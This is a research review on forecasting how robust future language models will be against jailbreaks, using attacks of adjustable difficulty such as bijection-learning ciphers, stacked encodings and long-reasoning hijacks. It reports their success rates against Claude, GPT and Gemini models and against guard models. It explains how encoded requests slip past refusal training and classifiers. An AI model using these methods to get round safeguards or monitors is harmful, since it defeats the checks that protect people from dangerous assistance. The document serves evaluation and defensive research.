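# Using attacks of adjustable difficulty to forecast how robust future AI models will be

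## What is being forecast, and why attack difficulty might help

Companies that build large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or built it to refuse. It may present the request as role play or disguise the wording. Evaluators can only measure how well existing models resist jailbreaks, but many of the decisions that depend on their results concern future models. Forecasting robustness means using measurements on existing models to estimate how well a future one will resist jailbreaks.

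Some jailbreaks have a difficulty setting, a number the evaluator can adjust to make the attack easier or harder for the target model to follow. For example, if the attack uses a code to replace letters in a request, the evaluator can change the share of letters replaced. If the attack's success changes with difficulty in a regular way, and this pattern shifts regularly from weaker models to stronger ones, an evaluator might be able to extend the pattern to a model stronger than any tested so far.

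### What evaluators measure

The safeguards under test are the model's refusal training and separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. If someone asks a chatbot how to culture a dangerous pathogen, the model may decline, or it may start to answer and a classifier may cut the answer off.

Evaluators usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a relevant, harmful answer. An attack that gets such answers to 50 requests out of 200 has an ASR of 25%. An ASR means little without the attack budget, which is the number of attempts allowed per request before the attack counts as failed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published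 comparison of two attacks, one with a single scored output per request and the other with 392. An attack that succeeds on only 1% of attempts at a request has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. They also sent harmful requests with no jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, and the ASR was 83% with 50 samples per request at a setting that made outputs very random.

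Someone also has to decide what counts as success. The judge, a person or another model, may for example be fooled by a reply that opens agreeably and then gives nothing away. Chouldechova and colleagues wrote the effect of such mistakes as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two models have the same α of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected ASR is nevertheless 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the judge's errors on the second lean towards false alarms. This ought to worry forecasters in particular. A judge whose errors change as models get abler can produce a trend where none exists.

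The last ingredient is a capability score, a benchmark result used to measure how able a model is. The simplest is the percentage of correct answers on a single test such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built a broader score from twelve benchmarks, including MMLU. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and scored each model along the one direction in which models differ most (the first principal component). Among chat models, this score captured 70.8% of the variance in benchmark results, so it reflects most, but far from all, of the differences between them.

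### A decision about a model nobody can test yet

Before the next model finishes training, a developer has to decide how much classifier work to fund. It may also have to decide whether to publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it run. Once the weights are public, users can easily remove the refusal training, and the developer can no longer fix weaknesses that testers find.

Test results also go out of date quickly. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute had experts attack two leading systems released six months apart. The experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests. This took them 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than 7 hours on the later one. An evaluator who had projected the earlier result forward would have badly underestimated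 the later system's robustness. Projecting the improvement forward would also have been wrong, because some other recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. The Institute warned readers not to treat its report as a forecast.

### Four things "robustness" can mean

Before forecasting robustness an evaluator has to choose which quantity to forecast, and there are at least four candidates.

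One quantity to forecast is the success rate of a fixed attack, which the evaluator keeps at the same difficulty for every model. A developer can use this forecast to judge whether a jailbreak already in circulation is likely to work on the next release. Another quantity is the peak success rate of a retuned attack, which is the highest attack success rate across all the difficulty settings the evaluator tries on each model. This is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

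Success at a fixed difficulty can fall while peak success rises. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that at difficulty 5 an attack succeeds on 60% of requests against an older model and 10% against a newer one. At difficulty 15, the older model cannot interpret the request, so the attack never succeeds, while the newer model can, and the attack succeeds 70% of the time. Someone who tested only difficulty 5 would report a large gain in safety, even though peak success rose from 60% to 70%.

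A third quantity is how useful the answers are. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a judge that scores both the model's willingness to answer and the quality of its answer. It found that existing automated judges had greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, partly because jailbreaks made models less competent. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) named this loss of accuracy the "jailbreak tax" and reported losses of up to 91%. It found no clear link between an attack's success rate and the size of the loss, and more capable models did not lose less accuracy.

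Newer evidence conflicts with that last point. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions with known answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed its maximum thinking effort. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes these models, and they tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best, as a determined attacker would. Their result is more relevant to a forecast about frontier models because the models are newer and most of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers working against deployed safeguards. They advise developers not to count on this loss of capability in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. However,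 in a preliminary experiment on a task that required the model to act over several steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training still lost 40% on average.

The fourth quantity is the time or money an attacker must spend. In the AI Security Institute's comparison, the attacks it found on the two systems performed similarly once built, but the expert effort needed rose roughly fortyfold. A forecaster tracking peak success would have seen almost no progress. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, measures the cost of the attacker's search in dollars and finds that it varies more than a hundredfold among four leading models.

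Developers have not settled on a way to combine such quantities. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. The scale it proposed for cyber jailbreaks, as reported by IT Brief New Zealand, scores the capability an attacker gains, how broad that gain is, how easily it can be turned into a weapon, and how easily others could discover the jailbreak, but not ASR.

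### Will abler models be harder to jailbreak?

A more capable model should be better at working out what a request is for, even when it is presented as fiction, so it should refuse harmful requests more reliably. Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which language models grade answers to 80 multi-turn questions. But MT-Bench rewards answers that people like, so its scores are weak evidence of how a model behaves under attack.

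Direct tests of resistance give the optimist less support. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven open models and found a correlation of −0.64 between size and ASR. Larger models tended to have lower ASRs, as the optimist hopes, but with only seven models this could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Model family also seems to matter a lot: a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters had an ASR of 62.0%, against 30.8% for a Llama model less than half its size. The AI Security Institute compared robustness with scores on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, and found that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). In its view, the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. Some scattered results do support the optimist. Cisco, for example, found that the ASR of multi-turn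 attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on, though this result covers only one model.

The pessimistic case starts from the fact that more capable models can understand disguised requests that weaker ones cannot. It goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and an attacker can exploit the conflict between these aims. The second, which matters more here, is mismatched generalization. A model first learns from a large and varied body of text, then gets safety training on a much narrower set of examples, so it picks up abilities that the safety training doesn't cover. If an attacker phrases a harmful request in a form that the model can read but was not trained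 to refuse, the model may answer it.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Their main test set held 32 requests, drawn or adapted from the developers' own safety testing, and they sorted every response by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. One method put the request into a well-known text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an on-topic answer to one of the 32 encoded requests and unclear responses to 29. It also failed on a harmless control request in the same encoding, which suggests that it couldn't read the encoding rather than that it was being careful. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and it answered 11 of the requests and refused 21.

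Role-play attacks showed the opposite trend, with the strongest succeeding on 97% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% against GPT-4. Comparing these two models therefore supports the optimist on one kind of attack and the pessimist on another. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks succeeded.

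The evidence for an effect of scale is thin, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 differed in much besides size and 32 requests is a small sample. The argument for such an effect is stronger. Wei and colleagues reasoned that scaling does not remove the conflict between objectives, because the conflict comes from what developers train models to do. Scaling also does not guarantee that safety training will generalize as widely as ability does, and each new ability is one more thing to defend. They concluded that safeguards may have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity. For example, a filter built on a weaker model will miss messages written in a form that the weaker model cannot interpret. The AI Security Institute made the same point two years later about monitoring models that do not understand the language or encoding of a conversation.

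Parity also suggests that the optimist and the pessimist may both be partly right. More capable models may be better both at reading disguises and at recognizing the harmful requests they hide, so robustness depends on which ability grows faster. Zhu and colleagues recently found that Claude Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Their test questions were ordinary benchmark items, so the result doesn't show whether the models' safeguards would have caught harmful requests in the same ciphers.

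### What a graded setting adds

A well-known code has a single, fixed difficulty. A model either can or cannot read it, so a chart of success against capability jumps somewhere between the last model that fails and the first that succeeds. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) criticized earlier attacks for this and introduced one with adjustable difficulty. A jump is hard to forecast from. Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow a certain simple cipher and that GPT-5 might. That was a sensible guess, but their data could not be used to predict how often an attack using the cipher would succeed once a model could follow it.

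Varying how heavily a request is disguised gives a curve of attack success against difficulty for each model. Two thresholds describe this curve. The recognition limit is the difficulty above which the model's safeguards no longer recognise the request as harmful, and the comprehension limit is the difficulty above which the model can no longer follow it. An attack is most likely to succeed between them. If the recognition limit rises faster than the comprehension limit as models improve, the gap closes and the optimist is right. If the comprehension limit rises faster, the gap widens, and a retuned attack has a wider range of difficulties in which to succeed, even while old fixed attacks stop working. Real models will not switch cleanly at either limit, so in practice an evaluator looks for a hump in the curve and tracks its height and position from one model to the next.

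The setting also helps to separate two kinds of failure that ASR scores the same. A refusal and a garbled reply both count as zero, but only the garbled reply is likely to become a success with a more capable model. Methods that plot success against the capability gap (the attacker's capability score minus the target's) do not make this distinction.

The Institute's finding about effort still applies. The recognition limit depends partly on how much a developer chooses to put into refusal training and classifiers, and curves measured on older models don't capture that choice for the next one. Forecasters therefore have to state what they assume about the next model's safeguards.

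## The study that tied attack difficulty to model capability

The idea of using attack difficulty to forecast robustness goes back to October 2024, when Huang and colleagues at Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, described an attack called bijection learning. Their paper later appeared at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. A bijection is a one-to-one matching between two sets. Here it matches each letter of the alphabet with a replacement, making a code that anyone who knows the matching can reverse. The target model has to learn a randomly generated code during the conversation, read a harmful request written in it, and answer in the same code.

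Huang and colleagues generated the codes themselves, so they could adjust the difficulty to suit each model. They built the difficulty settings to make the attack more effective, and made the forecast only afterwards, when they compared how the settings performed on different models.

### Two ways to make a code harder

Dispersion is the number of letters, out of 26, that the code replaces, so at a dispersion of 0 the request stays in plain English. Encoding length is the number of characters that stand in for each replaced letter, so a code that uses two-digit numbers has an encoding length of two. Raising either setting makes the code harder to learn.

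Models also find a code harder when the replacements are digits rather than letters, so two codes with the same dispersion can differ in difficulty. On one set of requests, for example, Huang and colleagues attacked both Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a dispersion of 16, but the code for Haiku used letters and the code for Sonnet used two-digit numbers. To put several models on one chart, the researchers needed another measure of how hard each code was, which they got by giving the models an ordinary exam in code.

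### What happened as the code got harder

Their five main targets were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku. They took harmful requests from two public collections, HarmBench (320 requests in its test set) and AdvBench-50 (50 requests). Each attempt at a request used a new random code. GPT-4o-mini labelled every response safe or unsafe. People then read the responses labelled unsafe and kept only those that gave practical, specific and factually correct help with something seriously harmful.

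This human check changed some models' scores much more than others. It lowered the HarmBench ASR of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 89.6% to 86.3%, but that of GPT-4o-mini from 82.2% to 64.1%. With the automated judge alone, all five models would have scored between 75% and 90%, and the gap between the two developers would have looked much smaller. The GPT models' scores may have dropped more partly because those models faced more attempts per request, and each extra attempt is another chance of a false alarm. Nobody checked the responses that GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, had labelled safe, so any successful attacks it missed were not counted.

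Huang and colleagues tested how difficulty affected success by attacking Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini across a range of dispersions. They used 35 HarmBench requests, five from each of seven risk categories, and made six attempts per request. On both models, ASR rose with dispersion, peaked somewhere in the middle and then fell.

The researchers also looked at how the attack failed. Some responses were stock refusals, and others were incoherent, such as one phrase repeated dozens of times. In a third group, the model coherently agreed to help but only repeated the request and asked what the user would like to know. At low dispersion, models understood the request and often refused it. As dispersion increased, refusals fell to zero and most failures were incoherent or useless replies. Eventually the model could not follow the code at all, and ASR fell to zero too.

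We would expect this hump if a model has separate limits for recognising a harmful request and for understanding it. The better evidence for separate limits is that, in the middle of the range, models wrote coherent, harmful answers to requests that they refused in an easier code. The falling refusal rate is weaker evidence because the researchers detected refusals by checking how a response began against a list of stock phrases, so a model that could produce only jumbled text would be counted as not refusing.

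The researchers translated the MMLU exam into each code, and every model's accuracy fell steadily as dispersion and encoding length increased. So even when the attack worked, it made the model less capable. This result is an early measurement of what later researchers called the jailbreak tax.

### From one model's curve to a claim about scale

Huang and colleagues then plotted each model's ASR on the 35 requests, again with six attempts, against its MMLU accuracy under each code setting. The hardest codes are at the left of the chart, where accuracy is lowest, and the codes get easier towards the right.

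The study divides each model's curve into two stretches. In the "scaling regime", on the left, easier codes restore some of the model's ability, its harmful answers become more coherent, and ASR rises. In the "saturated regime", on the right, the code gets close to plain English, refusals return, and ASR falls even though accuracy is still improving. The names can mislead, because the code changes along the curve while the size of the model stays the same.

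They fitted a quadratic to each model's points:

ASR ≈ *a* + *bx* + *cx*²,

where *x* is MMLU accuracy under the code. If *c* is negative, the curve is a hump whose top lies at *x* = −*b*/(2*c*) and has a height of *a* − *b*²/(4*c*). This height estimates the model's peak success. A quadratic is a convenient way to find the top of a hump, but it forces the two sides to be mirror images, and there is no obvious reason why refusals should return at the same rate as comprehension fades.

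In the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, ASR rose and then fell as the codes got easier, but in the Gemini models it kept rising. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that the Gemini models refused so few of the requests that harder codes added more failures from misunderstanding than they removed from refusals.

A later replication, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026), found the same thing on another model. It tested bijection learning on three small open models with 100 HarmBench requests, varying dispersion over six levels along with a second setting, for 36 combinations in all. On Mistral-7B, the highest ASR was 81%, reached with no letters replaced, while settings that replaced letters reached at most 28%. A code adds little when a model already answers most harmful requests in plain English.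 An evaluator can still record such a model's peak ASR, but the setting where that peak occurs doesn't indicate how well the model can decode disguised requests.

The claim about scale comes from comparing the humps within a model family. Huang and colleagues report that the more capable model's hump peaked at a higher MMLU accuracy and a higher ASR. The higher accuracy is not surprising, since a more capable model starts with more accuracy to lose, but it matters for harm because the answers an attacker gets at the peak come from a model that has kept more of its knowledge. The higher ASR is more striking and supports their abstract's statement that more capable models "are more severely jailbroken by bijection attacks".

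The researchers predict that "we can devise bijections that current models cannot learn, but future models can". They based this on the far left of the chart, where every model failed on the hardest codes. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost all its measured ability when the code replaced every letter with a four- or five-digit number, so an attacker still has plenty of harder codes to try as models improve. They also say the attacks "may potentially grow even stronger at further scales".

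It would be surprising if the first prediction failed, because it requires only that models keep getting better at learning codes and that attackers can still find one the safeguards miss. The second is that peak success will rise, which requires safeguards to fall further behind comprehension with each generation. Huang and colleagues hedged this second prediction and gave no date, probability or expected ASR for any future model. They fitted a curve to each model but no equation linking the peaks of different models, so calculating any of these figures from their results would require further assumptions. Attackers have continued to use codes (19 of the 28 jailbreaks in Zhu and colleagues' 2026 collection use ciphers), but that doesn't settle whether peak success has risen.

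### The main results are less clear

The stronger-with-scale claim is based on 35 requests. Huang and colleagues also ran the attack on all 320 HarmBench test requests, using one setting for each model, and those results fit the claim much less well. The last column gives the average ASR of a single attempt, which they reported separately.

| Model | Letters replaced | Attempts allowed | ASR | Average ASR of one attempt |
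|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12 | 20 | 82.1% | 30.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 20 | 78.1% | 23.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 20 | 86.3% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 36 | 64.1% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 40 | 59.1% | 9.7% |

Haiku was the least capable of the three Claude models and Sonnet the most. Sonnet had the highest ASR, but Opus had a lower ASR than Haiku. GPT-4o had a lower ASR than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, despite facing slightly more attempts. Comparisons between developers support the claim even less. GPT-4o was much more capable than Claude 3 Haiku, yet its ASR was 23 points lower with twice as many attempts.

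The attack budgets differ because the researchers kept adding attempts until the gains tapered off. That is a sensible way to find out what a patient attacker could achieve, but it makes the ASR column hard to compare across developers. The formula for *K* independent attempts can't correct for this because it assumes that every request is equally easy. For GPT-4o, whose single-attempt ASR averaged 9.7%, the formula gives 98% after 40 attempts, but the real figure was 59.1%. The single-attempt column avoids the problem and ranks the five models in the same order.

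However, the gaps within each family are small. If we treat the results as independent samples of 320 requests, chance could easily produce the four-point gap between Haiku and Opus or the five-point gap between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. So the table doesn't show that more capable models resist the attack either better or worse.

The AdvBench-50 results are mixed on whether more capable models are easier to jailbreak. The attack reached 94% on Opus with 6 attempts per request and 94% on Sonnet with 9, while Haiku took 21 attempts to reach 92%. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones seem to have been quicker to jailbreak. But the attack succeeded on 44 of the 50 requests against GPT-4o-mini and only 33 against GPT-4o. The budgets were 47 and 39 attempts, respectively, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap because the gains from extra attempts had tapered off by then.

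Huang and colleagues could fairly reply that the 35-request comparison is the better test of their claim. It allows every model six attempts and covers many settings to find the peak, whereas the main table depends on having picked a good setting for each model. They ran their larger searches only on the cheaper models, so the settings for Opus and GPT-4o may have been poor, in which case the table understates how vulnerable those models were. The choice of setting can make a large difference. In Maple and colleagues' replication, the best ASR on each model was five to eight times the average across settings.

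The better-designed comparison was also the smaller one because each attempt used roughly 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one). Testing a single setting on 35 requests with six attempts each could therefore take between 5 and 10 million tokens. With only 35 requests, a different outcome on one request changes a model's result by almost three percentage points. If we again treat the results of two models as independent, they would need to differ by more than about 20 points to rule out chance. Adding more settings smooths the curve but doesn't fix this, because every setting uses the same 35 requests.

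The small number of models is another limitation. If capability had no effect, the more capable model in a family of two would still have the higher peak half the time, and three such families would all show this pattern one time in eight. The models in a family also differ in more than capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out later than Claude 3 Opus, and Anthropic may have changed its safety training in between, so a difference between them could come from capability or safety training. Maple and colleagues' results suggest that safety training can easily outweigh capability at this scale. Their best ASR was 52% on Qwen3-0.6B, 81% on the much larger Mistral-7B, and only 17% on Llama-3.1-8B, which they chose as an example of strong alignment.

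Huang and colleagues did not hold out any model to test a forecast, but their main table allows a crude version of that test. Someone who drew a line through only the Haiku and Opus results would have predicted a further fall in ASR for Sonnet, but it rose by eight points.

The data do support a more modest conclusion, that fixed attacks became less effective across the Claude models while a retuned one kept working. The researchers also tried eleven codes from earlier papers, and counted a success if any of the eleven worked. Together, these fixed attacks succeeded on 39.7% of HarmBench requests against Haiku, 27.8% against Opus and 20.9% against Sonnet. Bijection learning, with its difficulty chosen for each model, stayed around 80% on all three. An evaluator who tracked only the older codes would have concluded that the Claude models were becoming steadily more robust. The GPT models do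 not repeat the pattern, as the older codes worked better on GPT-4o (28.1%) than on GPT-4o-mini (15.3%).

### Why would a harder code get past safeguards?

With so few models, the case for the prediction depends heavily on why the attack works. Huang and colleagues proposed an explanation they called computational overload. A model under this attack must decode the request, work out an answer, encode the answer, and judge whether the request is harmful, all at once and with limited computation. As the code gets harder, translation uses more of that computation, and the model does worse at the other tasks, including the safety check. Their evidence that the code makes the model worse at other tasks is the fall in MMLU scores.

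This explanation differs from mismatched generalization, which Wei and colleagues used to explain earlier attacks with codes. In their account, the safeguards fail because the input is unfamiliar, and they could fail even if the model could read it without effort.

The forecast depends on which account is right. If overload is the cause, a more capable model should have computation left over at any given difficulty, so its safeguards should work again at that difficulty and the attacker will have to use a harder code. The recognition limit would then rise with capability, and a capability score might predict it. If mismatch is the cause, the limit depends on how widely the developer's safety training generalises, so a developer could raise it sharply between two models of similar capability.

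In the dispersion experiments, replacing more letters makes a request both harder to read and less like anything in the safety training, so the experiments cannot separate the two effects. A better test would use a code that the model can read with almost no loss of ability. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, came close to this with a simple letter substitution. They gave newer models examples of the code and compared their performance with and without the substitution, using 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. Gemini 3 Flash lost 7.3 points on MMLU, 2 points on a set of maths problems and nothing on a set of science questions, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the rate rose from 0% to 12.0%, while its scores on the maths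 and science questions stayed high.

A code that barely affects Gemini 3 Flash's maths is unlikely to be overloading it. Mismatched generalization looks like a much better explanation. A weaker version of the overload explanation could still hold if the safety check degrades under load before benchmark scores do. Overload may also explain more about the older models, which lost a lot of accuracy under harder codes.

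Even if overload fully explained the attack's success, it would not imply that the attack gets stronger as models scale. Suppose a new model has twice the spare computation of an old one. The attacker can make the code harder until the new model is equally overloaded, so peak success is the same as before but occurs at a higher difficulty. The peak rises only if comprehension improves faster than the safety check, and the overload hypothesis gives no reason to expect that.

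### Adding a guard model

Developers can also add a guard, a separate model that reads the conversation and blocks it if it finds harmful content. Wei and colleagues' argument for safety-capability parity implies that a guard weaker than the target will miss requests written in codes that only the target can read. Huang and colleagues set out to test this.

They guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's inputs and outputs, and tried three models as guards. They used the code setting that had worked best on Sonnet alone, with six attempts at each HarmBench request. They also sent 100 plainly harmless requests in code, once each, to see how often the guards would block legitimate use. Without a guard, the attack success rate was 73.8%.

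GPT-4o-mini as the guard cut ASR by 9 points and blocked 12% of the harmless requests. Claude 3 Haiku cut ASR almost to zero, but only by blocking nearly everything, including 96% of the harmless requests. Both results fit the parity argument, since neither guard could reliably tell harmful coded requests from harmless ones. When the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard itself, it blocked none of the harmless requests, but it cut ASR by only 10 points and tripled the cost of running the system.

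Huang and colleagues found this surprising, and it fits poorly with both of their main ideas. The guard was exactly as capable as the target but missed most of the attacks, so equal capability was not enough. The guard also had less to do, because it only had to understand and classify the conversation, not compose a long answer in code. If overload were the main problem, the guard should have done much better than the target. Its failure again suggests that the model's ability to recognize harmful content did not carry over to text in code. However, the guards were general-purpose models following instructions, and a classifier trained for the job, particularly on coded conversations, might have caught more.

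The experiment gives forecasters a reason to measure the whole system, because the guards' errors differed so much that a curve for Sonnet alone would poorly predict Sonnet's robustness behind any of them. The experiment also kept the attack at the difficulty that worked best against Sonnet alone. An attacker who tuned the code against Sonnet and its guard together might have found a better setting, so the remaining success rate of about 64% is a lower bound on the attack's peak success against the whole system.

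## Choosing what to vary and measuring the response

Huang and colleagues made their attack harder by replacing more letters. Other researchers have stacked several codes or made the model reason for longer before it answers a harmful request. An evaluator can express any of these as a number and increase it, but that isn't enough to make a difficulty setting useful for forecasting.

### What makes a setting usable

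A higher difficulty setting has to mean a harder request for every model. Different codes can't simply be ranked from easy to hard, because the order can differ between models. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave four models harmful requests in nine codes and recorded how often each model decoded them. GPT-4o decoded 98% of the requests in one well-known code and 92% in another, while Gemini 1.5 Flash decoded none in the first and 92% in the second.

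The difficulty setting also has to extend well beyond what today's models can follow, or the strongest models will all get similar scores at one end of the scale. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) made roughly 50,000 attempts on each model with fixed disguises, and 0.17% succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. (These rates count attempts, so they are not comparable with an ASR that counts requests.) The result is reassuring about those particular disguises but of little use for forecasting, because an attack with no difficulty setting cannot show whether a harder version would also have failed or would have worked much better. Scores near 100% cause the same problem.

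A given setting should also pose roughly the same task to every model. The match will never be exact, because models split text into tokens differently and have seen different codes in training. Newly generated codes help with the second problem. The models that Handa and colleagues tested decoded harmless sentences 45% of the time when these were written in common codes and 16% of the time when they were written in newly invented ones, which suggests that familiarity matters a lot.

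Finally, the evaluator needs a harmless task in the same disguise to measure comprehension without refusals interfering. Handa and colleagues used 20 harmless sentences and 20 scrambled versions in which random characters replaced the real ones. Decoding success was about 23% lower on the scrambled versions, so the models were partly guessing from context. A model can guess at harmful requests in the same way, since they are ordinary sentences too, so the harmless sentences should resemble them in length and style. Benchmark questions can also serve as the harmless task. Zhu and colleagues found a strong correlation between how well Claude models decoded a question and whether they answered it correctly (*r* = 0.793).

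### Adding a second layer of code

Handa and colleagues also encoded requests with one code and then encoded the result with another. They used 50 requests from AdvBench and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table compares the best single code on each model with the two-layer encoding that worked best on GPT-4o.

| Model | ASR, best single code | Requests decoded, two layers | ASR, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
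| GPT-4o | 40% | 92% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66% | 2% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 8% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 0% | 46% |

On GPT-4o, the second layer added 19 successes out of 50, too many to attribute to chance. It lowered the ASR on the other three models, which could decode almost nothing. We would expect this if the second layer exceeded the weaker models' comprehension limits but not GPT-4o's.

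In the bottom row, Llama 3.1 8B decoded none of the requests, yet the judge counted 46% of the attacks on it as successes. Handa and colleagues suggest that a model can decode part of a request and infer the rest, and they saw this in some of the responses they read. The judge may also have marked some irrelevant answers as unsafe. The weaker models' scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much each explanation contributes.

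The number of layers is also a crude measure of difficulty. Handa and colleagues tried twelve two-layer versions on GPT-4o, varying the codes and how much of the prompt the second code covered. Depending on the version, GPT-4o decoded 0% to 92% of the requests, and ASR ranged from 8% to 78%. Five of the twelve did worse than the best single code, so an evaluator who tested only one of those five would have concluded that a second layer weakens the attack.

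### Turning reasoning on within one model

Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Three Minds, One Legend*, reduced this problem by drawing codes at random from a pool of eight and stacking one to six of them. They left out a ninth code because o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, decoded it only 45% of the time, compared with about 98% or more for each of the others. This makes the number of layers a more consistent measure of difficulty, at least for o4-mini.

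Their most useful experiment for forecasting used a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer either directly or after writing out a chain of reasoning. In both modes, the model recovered fewer of the original requests as the layers increased, while ASR rose and then fell. ASR peaked at two layers with reasoning off and at three layers with reasoning on, when the peak was higher, at more than 65%. With two or more layers, ASR was always higher with reasoning on.

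Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is cleaner than comparing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 8B. Those two models come from different developers and differ in size, training data and safety training, any of which could explain a difference in ASR. Switching reasoning on mainly changes how much the model works through the request before it answers. This is about as close as an outsider can get to improving a model's comprehension without changing its safeguards. The hump moved towards harder settings and grew taller, as the pessimist would predict.

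The comparison has several limitations. Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice that a request is harmful, which Nguyen and colleagues think may have helped against single-layer attacks. Anthropic may also have trained refusals differently in the two modes. New generations of models usually come with new safety training, so the experiment is better evidence about what happens when safeguards stay the same than about how the next release will behave. It also covers only one model, and its scale is so coarse that the peak can only fall on a whole number of layers.

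Nguyen and colleagues also give exact figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model recovered 98% of the requests with one layer, 99% with two and 92% with three, while ASR rose from 1.6% to 53.6% to 65.6%. Going from one layer to two therefore raised ASR by 52 points with no loss of comprehension, which looks more like mismatched generalization than computational overload.

However, the researchers' choice of requests probably exaggerates the jump. They tried 1,583 harmful requests on o4-mini in single codes, discarded the 1,287 that succeeded at least once, and drew their final 125 from the remaining 296. Because single codes had already failed on these requests, the set will score low at one layer on o4-mini, and probably on similar models too. Fixing the list of requests before running any attacks is safer.

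They also ran an adaptive version of the attack, which picks new codes in response to failures. Its ASR kept rising up to six layers, while the random version's fell from four layers onwards. The adaptive version counts a request as broken if any attempt so far has succeeded, so its curve can never fall, and only the random version shows where the hump is. The adaptive version's ASR reached 85.6% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a better estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

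### Making the model reason for longer

Another possible setting is the length of the harmless reasoning that comes before the model answers a harmful request. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) combines the harmful request with a long, harmless puzzle. The attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of 100 HarmBench requests against Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. These scores leave almost no room to see a trend, and the researchers do not report how ASR on those models changes with length.

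In a pilot on s1-32B, an open reasoning model, the researchers compared behaviour at different reasoning lengths. The model complied with 27% of 100 harmful requests when they cut its reasoning down to a placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. The trend is clear, but they don't report token counts for the three conditions. The prompt that produced the longest reasoning also contained different instructions, which may themselves have affected compliance.

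ASR changed less on GPT-5-mini, where the researchers varied OpenAI's reasoning-effort setting. It was 72% at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. The highest and lowest scores differ by only four of the 50 requests, so there is no sign of a trend. The researchers note that effort and the visible length of reasoning are different controls. Effort labels are also a poor scale for comparing developers, because "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning on two companies' models.

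Zhao and colleagues' best-controlled test of length measured the strength of an internal signal linked to refusal, instead of ASR. They found this signal by comparing the model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it raised ASR from 11% to 91%, so refusal clearly depends heavily on it. For the test, they took one long stretch of puzzle reasoning by Qwen3-14B and cut out the middle to make six versions, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, the signal weakened when the request was harmful and stayed fairly stable when it was harmless. They call this refusal dilution, meaning that as the harmless text grows, the model pays proportionally less attention to the harmful request.

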